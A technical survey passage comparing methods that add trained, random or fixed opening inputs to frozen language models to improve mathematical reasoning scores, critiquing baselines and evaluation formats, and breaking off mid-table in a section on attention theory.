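On a mathematics problem, the model writes out a solution, often hundreds of tokens long, before giving the answer, whereas ACRE and RAVEN require only a word or a letter. Trained input vectors therefore affect the answer indirectly, by changing what the model writes early in the solution, which the rest then builds on. The six methods below all freeze the transformer blocks and the embedding table and add a few vectors to the text.

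The most common test is GSM8K, a set of school word problems with 1,319 test questions. MATH500 has 500 harder problems, and AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year. StrategyQA tests commonsense with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

SoftCoT, INTACT and IMAX learn from worked solutions or correct answers. TTSV, LTPO and Soft Reasoning use only the frozen model's own output, such as its confidence, so their vectors receive no new information about the task. If a confidence-based method raises a score, the model must already have been capable of whatever the higher score required, so the gain is better evidence for elicitation than a gain from labelled examples. However, the gain may come from a modest change, such as finishing the solution and putting the answer in the place the scoring program checks.

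### Vectors from a second network

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SoftCoT*, use a small assistant model to produce the vectors. The assistant, LLaMA-3.2-1B, reads the problem followed by a few placeholder tokens, and its last layer gives one vector $t_{\text{assist}}$ at each placeholder. A linear projection converts these to the length of the large model's embeddings:

$$T_{\text{soft}} = \text{Linear}_\theta(t_{\text{assist}}).$$

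The large model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, receives the question followed by these vectors, then writes its solution as usual. Both models are frozen, and only the projection is trained. The training data are worked solutions, and the loss covers every token of the steps and the answer.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.0%, and the average over five benchmarks rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the large model, the average rose more, from 70.3% to 75.1%. Nearly half of that gain comes from StrategyQA, where accuracy rose from 49.7%, about what coin-flipping would give, to 60.6%. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) reports 72.6% on that benchmark for the same untrained model. Using a different prompt or scoring program apparently raised the score by twice as much as adding the vectors did.

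The comparisons in the SoftCoT paper also suggest that the vectors contain little reasoning. When the assistant model wrote a short hint in ordinary words instead, LLaMA's average was 69.7%, less than a point below the result with trained vectors. On GSM8K with Qwen models, accuracy was 85.8% whether the assistant had 0.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. When Xu and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem and took the most common answer, the untrained LLaMA's GSM8K score rose by almost eleven points to 90.4%, and SoftCoT scored only 0.2 points higher, at 90.6%.

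SoftCoT is at least cheap. Ye and colleagues timed it at 5.9 seconds per GSM8K problem, against 5.8 for the plain model.

*INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assistant with a purpose-built encoder of 107 million parameters. The encoder takes the frozen model's last-layer vectors for the question and returns four new vectors. The frozen model then processes the question together with these vectors, and the encoder uses the result to produce four more. After four rounds, a 60-token question has grown to 76 positions, and the frozen model writes its solution without further input from the encoder.

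Training has two stages. In the first, the frozen model serves as its own teacher. It receives the question $x$ with the first $i$ steps of a worked solution, $z_{1:i}$, and also the question with the first $i$ blocks, $v_{1:i}$, in their place. The encoder learns to make the model's predictions for the rest of the solution, $u_i$, the same in both cases:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \frac{1}{|u_i|}\sum_t \text{KL}\Big(p(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:i}, u_{i,<t})\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, v_{1:i}, u_{i,<t})\Big),$$

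where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A second term keeps the model's freely written text close to what it would have written without the vectors. This term turned out to be essential. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B wrote only 80 tokens per problem and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 42.9%.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates several solutions to each problem, and each solution receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the encoder to make the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

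The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens written on GSM8K. Tire and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each model on 385,000 examples. The "other tests" are three more sets of arithmetic problems.

| Frozen model | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, INTACT | Other tests, alone | Other tests, INTACT | Tokens, alone | Tokens, INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0 | 48.7 | 47.8 | 54.5 | 252 | 215 |
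| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8 | 79.3 | 66.5 | 68.8 | 261 | 195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3 | 83.6 | 53.9 | 72.1 | 754 | 182 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 273 | 145 |

The largest gain, 11 points on the 8B model, came partly from formatting. The model often kept writing after it had given its answer, so it averaged 754 tokens under a limit of 768. With the chat format it was trained on, it stopped properly and scored 78.4%, which accounts for about half of the gain. The remaining 5.2 points are still more than SoftCoT gained. The shorter solutions also save time. On the 3B model, the average time per problem fell from 4.2 to 3.4 seconds, including the encoder's time.

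Changing the weights can raise scores further. Tire and colleagues fine-tuned the whole 8B model and got 87.3% on GSM8K when the training solutions were written in full sentences, but 74.2% when they were terse calculator expressions. This gap casts some doubt on the SoftCoT paper's explanation that LoRA training lowered LLaMA's score from 79.6% to 75.7% because the model forgot earlier skills. The style of the training solutions may matter as much as forgetting.

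The INTACT vectors do depend on the question. When the 8B model received vectors meant for a different problem, its accuracy dropped from 84.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the model with no vectors at all. But that doesn't show that the gain requires vectors made for each question. Tire and colleagues also trained 16 vectors that were the same for every question, which is an ordinary soft prompt, and compared them with an encoder trained on the same mix of mathematics, science and code. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-3B:

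| | Mathematics | Science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 68.8 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| The same 16 vectors for every question | 70.9 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| Encoder | 71.1 | 73.6 | 61.6 |

On mathematics the fixed vectors did as well as the encoder, so the gain there seems to come from a general change in how the model writes its solutions. On science and commonsense the encoder did far better. Stored answers can't easily explain the 19-point gain on commonsense, because the training data contained no commonsense questions. Nor is it well explained by the scoring program missing the frozen model's answers, since the program found an answer in at least 99.2% of that model's replies on every benchmark but one. But the encoder has six attention layers of its own and may solve part of the problem itself, as the image encoders in the puzzle experiments may have done.

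### Reinforcement learning with frozen weights

Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally changes all of a model's weights. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) kept the weights frozen and trained only soft prompts. They started with the embeddings of written instructions, for example to introduce variables and solve the equations exactly, or to split the problem into cases. They then trained these vectors freely.

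For each problem the model writes four solutions with one soft prompt and four with another. Each solution $y$ to problem $x$ under prompt $z$ earns

$$R(x,y) + \beta \log q_\phi(z \mid x, y),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term, with $\beta = 0.01$, rewards solutions from which a small classifier can tell which prompt was in use. Its purpose is to keep the prompts from converging on the same style. They call the method IMAX, and trained it on 7,500 competition problems. The scores below are the percentage of correct solutions over four attempts per problem.

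| Model and test | Untrained | Written instructions | Trained soft prompts (IMAX) | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 53.4 | 56.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 32.9 | 34.4 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 59.7 | 53.5 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 55.4 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 65.3 |

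Soft prompts gained a lot, and training all the weights gained more in every row. IMAX cost between a third and a sixth as much to train. (On AMC, another competition, words alone did most of the work. Written instructions raised Qwen3-4B from 22.8% to 35.2%, and training added only three points more.)

Much of the gain comes from the model more often solving problems it could already solve some of the time. The untrained Qwen3-4B solved 90.6% of the GSM8K problems in at least one of four attempts, although only 59.7% of its attempts were correct. IMAX raised the share solved at least once to just 94.5%. The paper's text mistakenly reports a larger gain of this kind, from 46.0% to 69.2%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on AMC with reinforcement learning on soft prompts. The paper's table gives 68.2% for the untrained model, and 46.0% is the score of the version with all weights trained.

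Xu and colleagues also trained soft prompts to imitate worked solutions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, these prompts scored 58.4% on GSM8K, compared with 67.4% for IMAX. On MATH500 they scored 28.5%, which is worse than no training. A worked solution contains much more information than a mark of right or wrong, so if soft prompts improved results by storing knowledge about the task, worked solutions should help more. The result fits better with the idea that the prompts select among problem-solving methods the model already has.

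### Training on uncertainty instead of answers

TTSV, which stands for test-time steering vectors, does without correct answers altogether. Kang, Shi and Chen (2025), in *Model Whisper*, put 20 trainable vectors in front of each test question and let the frozen model write the start of a solution. At each position $t$ they compute the entropy of its prediction for the next token,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

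which is near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one token and large when it spreads it over many. Training adjusts the vectors to lower the average entropy. After 20 passes through the unlabelled test questions, the same vectors go in front of every question for the real attempt. They add almost nothing to the time per question, but someone needs to have the whole test in advance and generate text for all of it 20 times.

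Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 74.4% on MATH500 and from 42.5% to 65.0% on AMC. Qwen3-4B, a newer model trained to reason at length, rose from 51.8% to 60.2% on MATH500. LLaMA-3.1-8B did not improve, going from 50.6% to 49.4%.

Kang and colleagues trained the LLaMA vectors at a learning rate 200 times smaller than the one they used for the Qwen models, because LLaMA's entropy collapsed within a few steps at the higher rate. The vectors may therefore hardly have moved. But a method that lowers entropy by changing all the weights shows the same contrast between the models, with an average gain of 14.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.2 on LLaMA. The outcome seems to depend more on the model than on which part of it is trained.

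A gain of 23 points from training without any answers is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve these problems, but weaker evidence that lower uncertainty improves reasoning about a particular problem. When Kang and colleagues trained a separate set of vectors for each question, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math rose only from 39.4% to 43.4% on MATH500, whereas one set trained on all the questions raised it to 68.4%. Vectors trained on MATH500 also raised the 7B model from 12.9% to 26.5% on Minerva Math, another test, more than the 22.8% it reached with vectors trained on Minerva Math itself. Even a single vector helped a good deal. These results point to something the questions have in common, perhaps how the model lays out or ends a solution.

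If so, many different vectors might have the same effect. The Qwen vectors started as random numbers, so some of the gain may have been present before training. A later re-run of three of these methods examines this by comparing them with random vectors.

### A separate search for every problem

Ye and colleagues' own method, LTPO (latent thought policy optimization), starts from scratch on each problem. It adds a few placeholder tokens after the question, usually between 2 and 10, and treats their embeddings $H$ as the thing to improve. At each step it adds random noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, runs the frozen model once without generating text, and scores the model's confidence at each placeholder as

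$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top-}k}\log p(v).$$

This looks backwards at first, since a minus sign in front of log-probabilities usually measures surprise. But the sum runs over the $k$ likeliest tokens, often ten. If one token takes nearly all the probability, the other nine get very little, and their large negative logarithms push the score up. The average over the placeholders is the reward $R$, and the embeddings then move towards the noise in proportion to it:

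$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\, R\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

After about 20 steps, the method keeps the vectors that had the highest reward and the model writes its solution.

The default settings are $\sigma = 5$ and $\eta = 0.005$, and the rewards that Ye and colleagues quote are around 5. The first update therefore moves the embeddings by $0.005 \times 5 / 25$, or a thousandth, of the noise just added. The noise shrinks by 10% per step, so later updates are larger relative to it, but even the last is only about 5% of the noise. In practice the search comes close to trying 20 random variations and keeping the one with the highest confidence.

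On LLaMA-3.1-8B, LTPO raised the average over five mathematics tests from 42.4% to 48.7%. The same prompt with the placeholders' original embeddings gave 45.9%. The optimization accounts for the remaining 2.7 points, and most of that comes from two AIME tests. On AIME 2024, LTPO solved five of 30 problems (16.7%), compared with three for the unoptimized placeholders and two for the ordinary prompt. The gains on other models were smaller, for instance from 54.5% to 56.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on commonsense questions changed little, with StrategyQA going from 71.5% to 72.2% on LLaMA, although Qwen2.5-7B gained 12 points on a test of reasoning about dates.

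Ye and colleagues chose the noise, learning rate and number of placeholders separately for each test, using labelled GSM8K and ASDiv problems held out from training, so the settings depended partly on correct answers. With one fixed configuration, LTPO on LLaMA scored below the untuned placeholders on all three larger tests (80.3% against 80.7% on GSM8K, for example) but solved one more problem on each AIME test. These results provide very little evidence that optimizing for confidence helped this model.

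The search adds little computing time because it generates no text. With LTPO, a GSM8K problem took 5.7 seconds, about the same as without it. An AIME 2024 problem took 32 seconds instead of 63 because the solutions were shorter.

Confidence can also lead to the wrong answer. One problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The correct answer, 2220, had a reward of 4.8, while a solution ending in 120 had 6.4, although 120 contains a 1. Ye and colleagues put the general condition in terms of gradients: a small step towards higher confidence makes a correct answer more likely only if

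$$\nabla_H J_{\text{conf}} \cdot \nabla_H J_{\text{corr}} > 0,$$

where $J_{\text{conf}}$ and $J_{\text{corr}}$ are the expected confidence and the expected correctness. Nobody can check this at test time, because it requires the answer.

*Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches over the embedding of the answer's first token. The method starts from the embedding $z$ of the model's most likely first token and makes several noisy copies, $x_i = z + \sigma\varepsilon_i$. From each copy, the model generates a full solution by always taking the most likely next token, so the copy determines the whole text. The same model then takes all the solutions together as input and generates a new one. Each candidate solution scores 1 if its answer agrees with the new solution's and 0 if not, plus a term for how probable its wording is.

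Bayesian optimization uses these scores to choose the next embedding. It fits a statistical model that estimates the score and its uncertainty at each point in the space, then tries the point with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. Because this works badly in thousands of dimensions, the search is limited to a random 50-dimensional subspace. The search runs for at most four rounds, and on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt, it stopped after one round for 65% of problems.

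The method raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 53.0% to 79.4% on GSM8K and from 58.5% to 67.2% on StrategyQA. Much of that gain comes from making several attempts. On GSM8K, ordinary sampling with a majority vote reached 73.6%, and starting from several different first words reached 73.9%. Without the agreement score, the method still reached 76.8%. Searching over the first 20 tokens instead of one lowered accuracy to 52.2%, so more freedom in the input doesn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues report that their GSM8K test with worked examples in the prompt took 23 minutes, compared with 185 for a tree search that scored almost four points lower. The method still takes much more computation than writing one solution.

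### One model, several starting scores

Four of these papers tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on GSM8K, so their results can be set side by side. The last column gives the best simpler alternative in each paper.

| Method | Learns from | Untrained | With vectors | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftCoT | worked solutions | 79.6 | 81.0 | 80.8, hint in words |
| INTACT | worked solutions, then correct answers | 72.3 | 83.6 | 78.4, chat format |
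| LTPO | own confidence | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.7, untuned placeholders |
| Soft Reasoning | own judgement and fluency | 53.0 | 79.4 | 73.9, several first words |

The papers' scores with vectors are within about four points of each other, while their scores for the untrained model differ by almost 27. Most of the difference in reported gains therefore comes from the untrained scores. Prompts, length limits and scoring programs can change this model's score more than any of the methods did.

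SoftCoT and LTPO beat the simpler alternatives by less than a point, and INTACT and Soft Reasoning beat them by just over five. INTACT used labelled data and an encoder that reads each question, and Soft Reasoning made several attempts and compared them at the end. None of the four results shows a large hidden ability that only trained vectors can reach. TTSV's results on the Qwen models are better evidence of such an ability, provided that no simpler change to the prompt has the same effect.

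### Unfreezing the embeddings in ordinary fine-tuning

One experiment tested the reverse case, whether changing the embeddings matters when training can change everything else. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 10,000 worked mathematics solutions. Their method adds a small layer that predicts the step from one token's embedding to the next, so they froze the embeddings to keep these targets from changing. For a fair comparison, they also froze the embeddings in ordinary fine-tuning, then repeated the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning that could change them.

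Kumar and colleagues found that models trained with their method need fewer steps to reach a correct answer, so they do better when solutions have to be short. With a limit of 512 steps on MATH500, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved over 40% of the problems with their method. After ordinary fine-tuning with frozen embeddings, it solved almost none, because the limit usually cut its solutions off before the answer. They report that their method keeps its advantage when ordinary fine-tuning trains the embeddings along with the blocks.

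This is weak evidence about a model with frozen blocks, because only trainable blocks can compensate for unsuitable embeddings. The result may also depend on the subject. School mathematics uses "apples" and "per day" in their usual senses, so the pretrained embeddings may need little adjustment. An ACRE puzzle uses "cyan" and "cylinder" far more artificially, so the same test might give a different result there.

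## Random vectors and fixed opening words as comparisons

Adding trained vectors to a prompt gives the model whatever training encoded in them, but also input unlike any it received in pretraining. *From Noise to Diversity* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trained vectors with random ones to separate these two effects.

They take the mean $\mu_E$ and standard deviation $\sigma_E$ of all the numbers in the model's embedding table, then draw each vector from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread:

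$$h_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_E \mathbf{1},\ \sigma_E^2 I).$$

A random vector is about as long as a word's embedding but stands for no word. This comparison adds 10 to 20 of them to the prompt, either at the start or after the question. Nothing is trained, so any gain has to come from abilities the model already had.

### Trained and random vectors under one evaluation

Kim and colleagues re-ran TTSV, SoftCoT and LTPO on two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models and scored every method with the same program. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs for random vectors and three runs for trained ones. AIME24, the 2024 AIME competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

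| Model and test | No vectors | Random | TTSV | SoftCoT | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 74.1 ± 1.4 | 72.3 ± 1.5 | 72.9 ± 1.2 | 74.1 ± 0.8 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 ± 0.2 | 84.1 ± 1.1 | 84.8 ± 1.2 | 84.7 ± 0.2 |
| 1.5B, AIME24 | 10.0 | 13.3 ± 5.3 | 6.7 ± 0.0 | 8.9 ± 1.6 | 7.8 ± 1.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 83.2 | 83.5 ± 0.6 | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 83.7 ± 0.3 | 82.9 ± 0.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 95.5 | 95.6 ± 0.1 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 94.9 ± 0.2 |
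| 7B, AIME24 | 13.3 | 16.7 ± 0.0 | 15.6 ± 1.6 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 13.3 ± 2.7 |

Random vectors did about as well as trained ones, but the trained vectors hardly improved on using no vectors at all. This is a problem for the three methods, at least on these models. It is much weaker support for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the gains from soft prompts come mainly from inserting vectors rather than from what the vectors learned, because there was very little gain to explain.

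The same difficulty affects Kim and colleagues' most direct experiments, in which they altered the trained vectors. The intact vectors had scored no better than an ordinary prompt, so there was little reason to expect a large change from destroying them. On the 1.5B model, replacing all of TTSV's vectors with random ones raised its MATH-500 score from 72.3% to 75.1%, while LTPO and SoftCoT changed by less than a point. They also shuffled the order of the trained vectors and, in another test, scrambled the numbers inside each one, which destroys its direction but keeps its length. Scrambling took TTSV from 72.3% to 71.9% and SoftCoT from 72.9% to 74.8%.

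The model does not simply ignore the vectors it gets. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained TTSV and SoftCoT on the 1.5B model at a learning rate 1,000 times higher, and the MATH-500 score fell to 4.2% with TTSV and 30.6% with SoftCoT. Random vectors did much less harm. Making them four times longer or shorter left the score at about 74%, and it took 128 of them to bring the score clearly below the ordinary prompt's, to 71.1%.

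On the 7B model, replacing the trained vectors with random ones lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 1.5 points for TTSV and 1.1 for SoftCoT, while LTPO stayed at 82.9%. Kim and colleagues read this as a modest advantage for trained vectors in two of the methods. For TTSV even that advantage is doubtful, because training may have left the vectors close to their random starting values. The learning rate was 0.00001, and 20 passes through 500 questions in batches of 16 make about 625 steps. AdamW changes each number by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so with a rate that falls steadily to zero, no number could change by much more than 0.003. The random vectors for this model have a standard deviation of 0.0226.

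### A chat format the model did not know

The large effects appeared on base models, which were not trained as chat assistants. Kim and colleagues gave them questions in ChatML, which uses special markers to separate the instructions, the user's question and the reply. Random vectors then raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 34.4% to 61.6% on MATH-500 and from 37.5% to 66.1% on GSM8K, averaged over five draws.

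They also tested the same models on plain text, without the chat markers, and the results put these gains in a different light:

| Base model and test | Chat format | Chat format, random vectors | Plain text, no vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 37.5 | 66.1 | 77.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 58.3 | 75.9 | 84.2 |

So the random vectors mostly restored the performance lost to the wrong format. Removing the format did as well or better in every row. When the format was already right, random vectors could be harmful. Placing them after the plain-text prompt lowered the 7B model's GSM8K score from 84.2% to 54.1% in a single run, possibly because they then came directly before the reply.

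The best position for the vectors also varied by model. The table reports results with the vectors before the prompt for the 1.5B model and after the question for the 7B model. In single runs with the positions swapped, the 1.5B model scored only 51.0% on MATH-500, and the 7B model fell slightly below its unaided score on GSM8K. The method provides no way to choose the position in advance.

TTSV's large reported gains on MATH-500 started from 51.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 39.4% for the 1.5B version. Both scores are close to what Kim and colleagues got with the wrong chat format, and far below the plain-text scores of 72.2% and 61.4%. If the two evaluations are comparable, a better prompt would have achieved most of the improvement, leaving about two points for TTSV on the larger model and seven on the smaller. Kim and colleagues did not run TTSV on the base models, so this is an inference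 from two papers with different scoring programs.

Random vectors mostly lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores. Placing them before the prompt reduced its score from 85.8% to 76.3% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 45.0% on MATH-500. Placing them after the question lowered its MATH-500 score by about three points and raised its GSM8K score by one.

Outside mathematics, scores improved consistently on programming. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 45.7% to 51.9% on HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, and the 7B version rose from 71.3% to 74.2%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

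### How noise could change a solution

The explanation that Kim and colleagues propose starts from how attention divides its weight. If a position can attend to $n$ real tokens and $L$ random vectors, the share of attention that goes to the random ones is

$$w = \frac{L}{L + n\,e^{g}},$$

where $g$ measures how much better the real tokens score on average. The output of the attention head is then

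$$o = (1-w)\,\tilde{o} + \eta.$$

Here $\tilde{o}$ is the average over the real tokens alone, and $\eta$ is the contribution of the random vectors. The size of $\eta$ is at most $w$ times that of the largest random value vector. With 20 random vectors, 100 real tokens and equal scores ($g=0$), the random vectors get a sixth of the attention. After the model writes another 500 tokens, they get about 3%. Real tokens usually score higher than random vectors, so the actual shares are smaller.

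The random vectors therefore mostly influence the first few words, and the rest of the solution builds on those words. In measurements on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, attention to the random vectors did fade as the solution got longer. However, the formula describes one attention head at a time and does not predict whether a changed opening will be better.

Sampling at a higher temperature also makes the first words more varied. It flattens the model's probabilities but keeps the tokens' ranking, whereas random vectors change the ranking. Kim and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Random vectors moved 22% of the first token's probability to candidates outside the model's usual top ten, and accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 73.3%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moved only 5%, but the higher temperature also applied to every later token, and accuracy fell to 20.8%.

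A competition problem from AIME24 shows how an opening can decide the result. It describes a list of positive integers with a sum of 30, a unique mode of 9, and a median that is a whole number not in the list. The median of an odd-length list is always one of its members, so the list must have an even length. In 16 ordinary attempts, the model considered even lengths three times and never found the answer. With new random vectors for each attempt, it considered even lengths six times and got the answer three times, although two of those solutions contained faulty steps.

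Across AIME24, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 20.0% to 36.7%, or from six problems to eleven. When one set of random vectors was reused for all 16 attempts, the model solved nine problems, the same number as with SoftCoT. On MATH-500, the share rose only from 91.8% to 92.8%. Zhu and colleagues use the same sensitivity in Soft Reasoning.

The effect was much larger on a set of 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four ordinary attempts. In eight further attempts, it solved 23.8% of them at least once without random vectors and 49.7% with them. This comparison somewhat favors the random vectors, because it includes only problems on which the ordinary prompt had mostly failed and leaves out any that the model usually solved but would have failed with random vectors. Even so, the model could evidently produce many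 correct solutions that it rarely began. Fine-tuning it on the correct solutions found with random vectors raised its average on five tests from 40.3% to 43.8%, while fine-tuning on the smaller set found without them raised it to 42.1%.

Kim and colleagues argue that trained soft prompts work through the same early disturbance, but their measurements only partly support this. Over the first 5% of a solution, average entropy was 0.133 without vectors and 0.194 with random ones. LTPO was fairly close to the random vectors at 0.166. SoftCoT reached 0.422, and TTSV, which trains for low entropy, was at 0.136, about the same as without vectors.

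### Choosing the first words

Researchers can also set the opening of an answer directly, in ordinary words. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of the answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, the first token was a full stop with a paragraph break and the second was "Okay". The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

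They found the opening without using any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to produce, sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 problems with each opening, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed with one another most often. For Qwen3-14B, the same search picked "Alright" and a comma.

| Model and test | No fixed opening | Fixed opening | Reinforcement learning |
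|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME24 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME24 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

On the harder competitions, reinforcement learning improved Olmo's results more than the two tokens did. But on MATH-500, much of what the model learned was apparently how to begin its answers. The training raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the untrained model was about as accurate as the trained one when it continued an opening the trained one had written.

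Part of the low starting score again comes from the prompt. The main prompt for Olmo ends in an instruction without a full stop, and the model's likely first tokens include "and" and "without", which continue the instruction instead of answering it. The full stop and paragraph break end the instruction, and they alone raised accuracy to 76.6%. The unfinished instruction can't be the whole explanation, since a second prompt, which ends with "Solution:", gave a similar gain, from 35.2% to 73.6%.

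Random words did not have this effect. Olmo scored between 27.0% and 42.3% with five random pairs of tokens, and at most 47.1% with a paragraph break followed by a random token. The gain here therefore depended heavily on the content of the opening, since merely disturbing the start did not help. Extra length does not explain the gain either. Solutions that began with "Okay" were longer on average, but some other openings produced solutions twice as long with worse results.

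Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's training. When they repeated a short version of that stage with "okay" changed to "chicken", accuracy on MATH-500 for answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as for "Okay" on the same data. In another run, they also put "Okay" in front of short questions in the training data. Starting an answer with "Okay" then made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The opening word works as a label for a kind of text, which the model then produces.

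A trained soft prompt could work the same way, by making the input resemble the start of a worked solution. That would be learned content, but very little of it, and a user could replace it with a well-chosen word.

The search found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors also did little for the instruction-trained version of this model, and TTSV left its MATH-500 score almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the structure of the reasoning-related text in a model's training data. If they are right, large gains from tiny changes to the input are partly due to how developers trained Qwen and Olmo.

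### Which gains the controls affect

When compared with the gains from random vectors or a better prompt, the small improvements from SoftCoT and LTPO are no longer evidence that their vectors learned anything useful, and TTSV's large improvements are much less impressive. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, a 2025 conference paper, had already found, according to its abstract, that ordinary soft prompts help little on reasoning tasks and sometimes make the results worse.

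These comparisons do, however, strengthen the case that the method elicits mathematical ability the model already has. Neither a random vector nor "Okay" contains information about algebra. Without a fixed opening, Olmo already solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the opening raised this only to 95.4%. The opening mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

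These comparisons do not cast doubt on some earlier results. INTACT's vectors stopped helping when they were made for a different question, so their content mattered. IMAX's prompts, trained with reinforcement learning, beat written instructions by a wide margin on several tests, though opening words found by search would have been a harder comparison.

These comparisons don't cover the puzzle results, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested ACRE or RAVEN. In the replication by Yun and colleagues, untuned LLaMA2-7B scored at or below chance on both. Each answer is a single word or letter, so there is no long solution for a better opening to redirect. Random vectors also made almost no difference on the multiple-choice tests. A more suitable prompt might still raise the untuned scores, but the label-free search would be a poor way to find one. It looks for openings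 that make the model's answers agree, and an opening that made the model answer "on" to every ACRE question would produce perfect agreement.

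## What theory says a changed input can make a fixed model do

An experiment can show that a trained input solved one task on one model, but it takes a proof to show that no input could make the model solve some other task. Such proofs exist for soft prompts and prefix-tuning. Researchers sometimes cite them as limits on tuning the input in general, but the best-known one doesn't apply to embedding-table tuning.

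### What an added vector does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, start from the attention formula. If $s_{ij}$ is the score between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, the token at $i$ gives the token at $j$ the share

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r} e^{s_{ir}}},$$

where $r$ runs over the content tokens, meaning the tokens of the actual text. A trained vector $v$ in front of the text adds one more weight, $e^{s_{i0}}$, to the sum at the bottom. It leaves the weights of the content tokens alone, so all their shares shrink by the same factor:

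$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0}),$$

where $A'_{i0}$ is the share that now goes to the added vector.

Suppose three content tokens have weights of 6, 3 and 1, so they get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the attention. Adding a prefix with a weight of 10 doubles the total to 20. The tokens now get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the prefix gets the other half. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio.

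Since the layer averages the value vectors by these shares, the prefix changes its output from $t_i$ to

$$t'_i = A'_{i0}\,W_V v + (1 - A'_{i0})\,t_i.$$

In the example, the new output is half the old output plus half the prefix's value vector $W_V v$, which is the same for every text. The prefix therefore pushes the output towards a fixed vector, and the text affects only how far the output moves.

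Several added vectors can push towards any weighted average of their values, which should widen the range of effects that training can produce. But Petrov and colleagues found that the model divided its attention among trained prefix vectors in almost the same way for every input, so the push still had a nearly constant direction.

### Changing a token's own embedding

Embedding-table tuning changes the content tokens themselves. Suppose training changes the second token's embedding so that its weight rises from 3 to 12. The weights are now 6, 12 and 1, and the second token gets twice as much attention as the first:

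| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Added vector |
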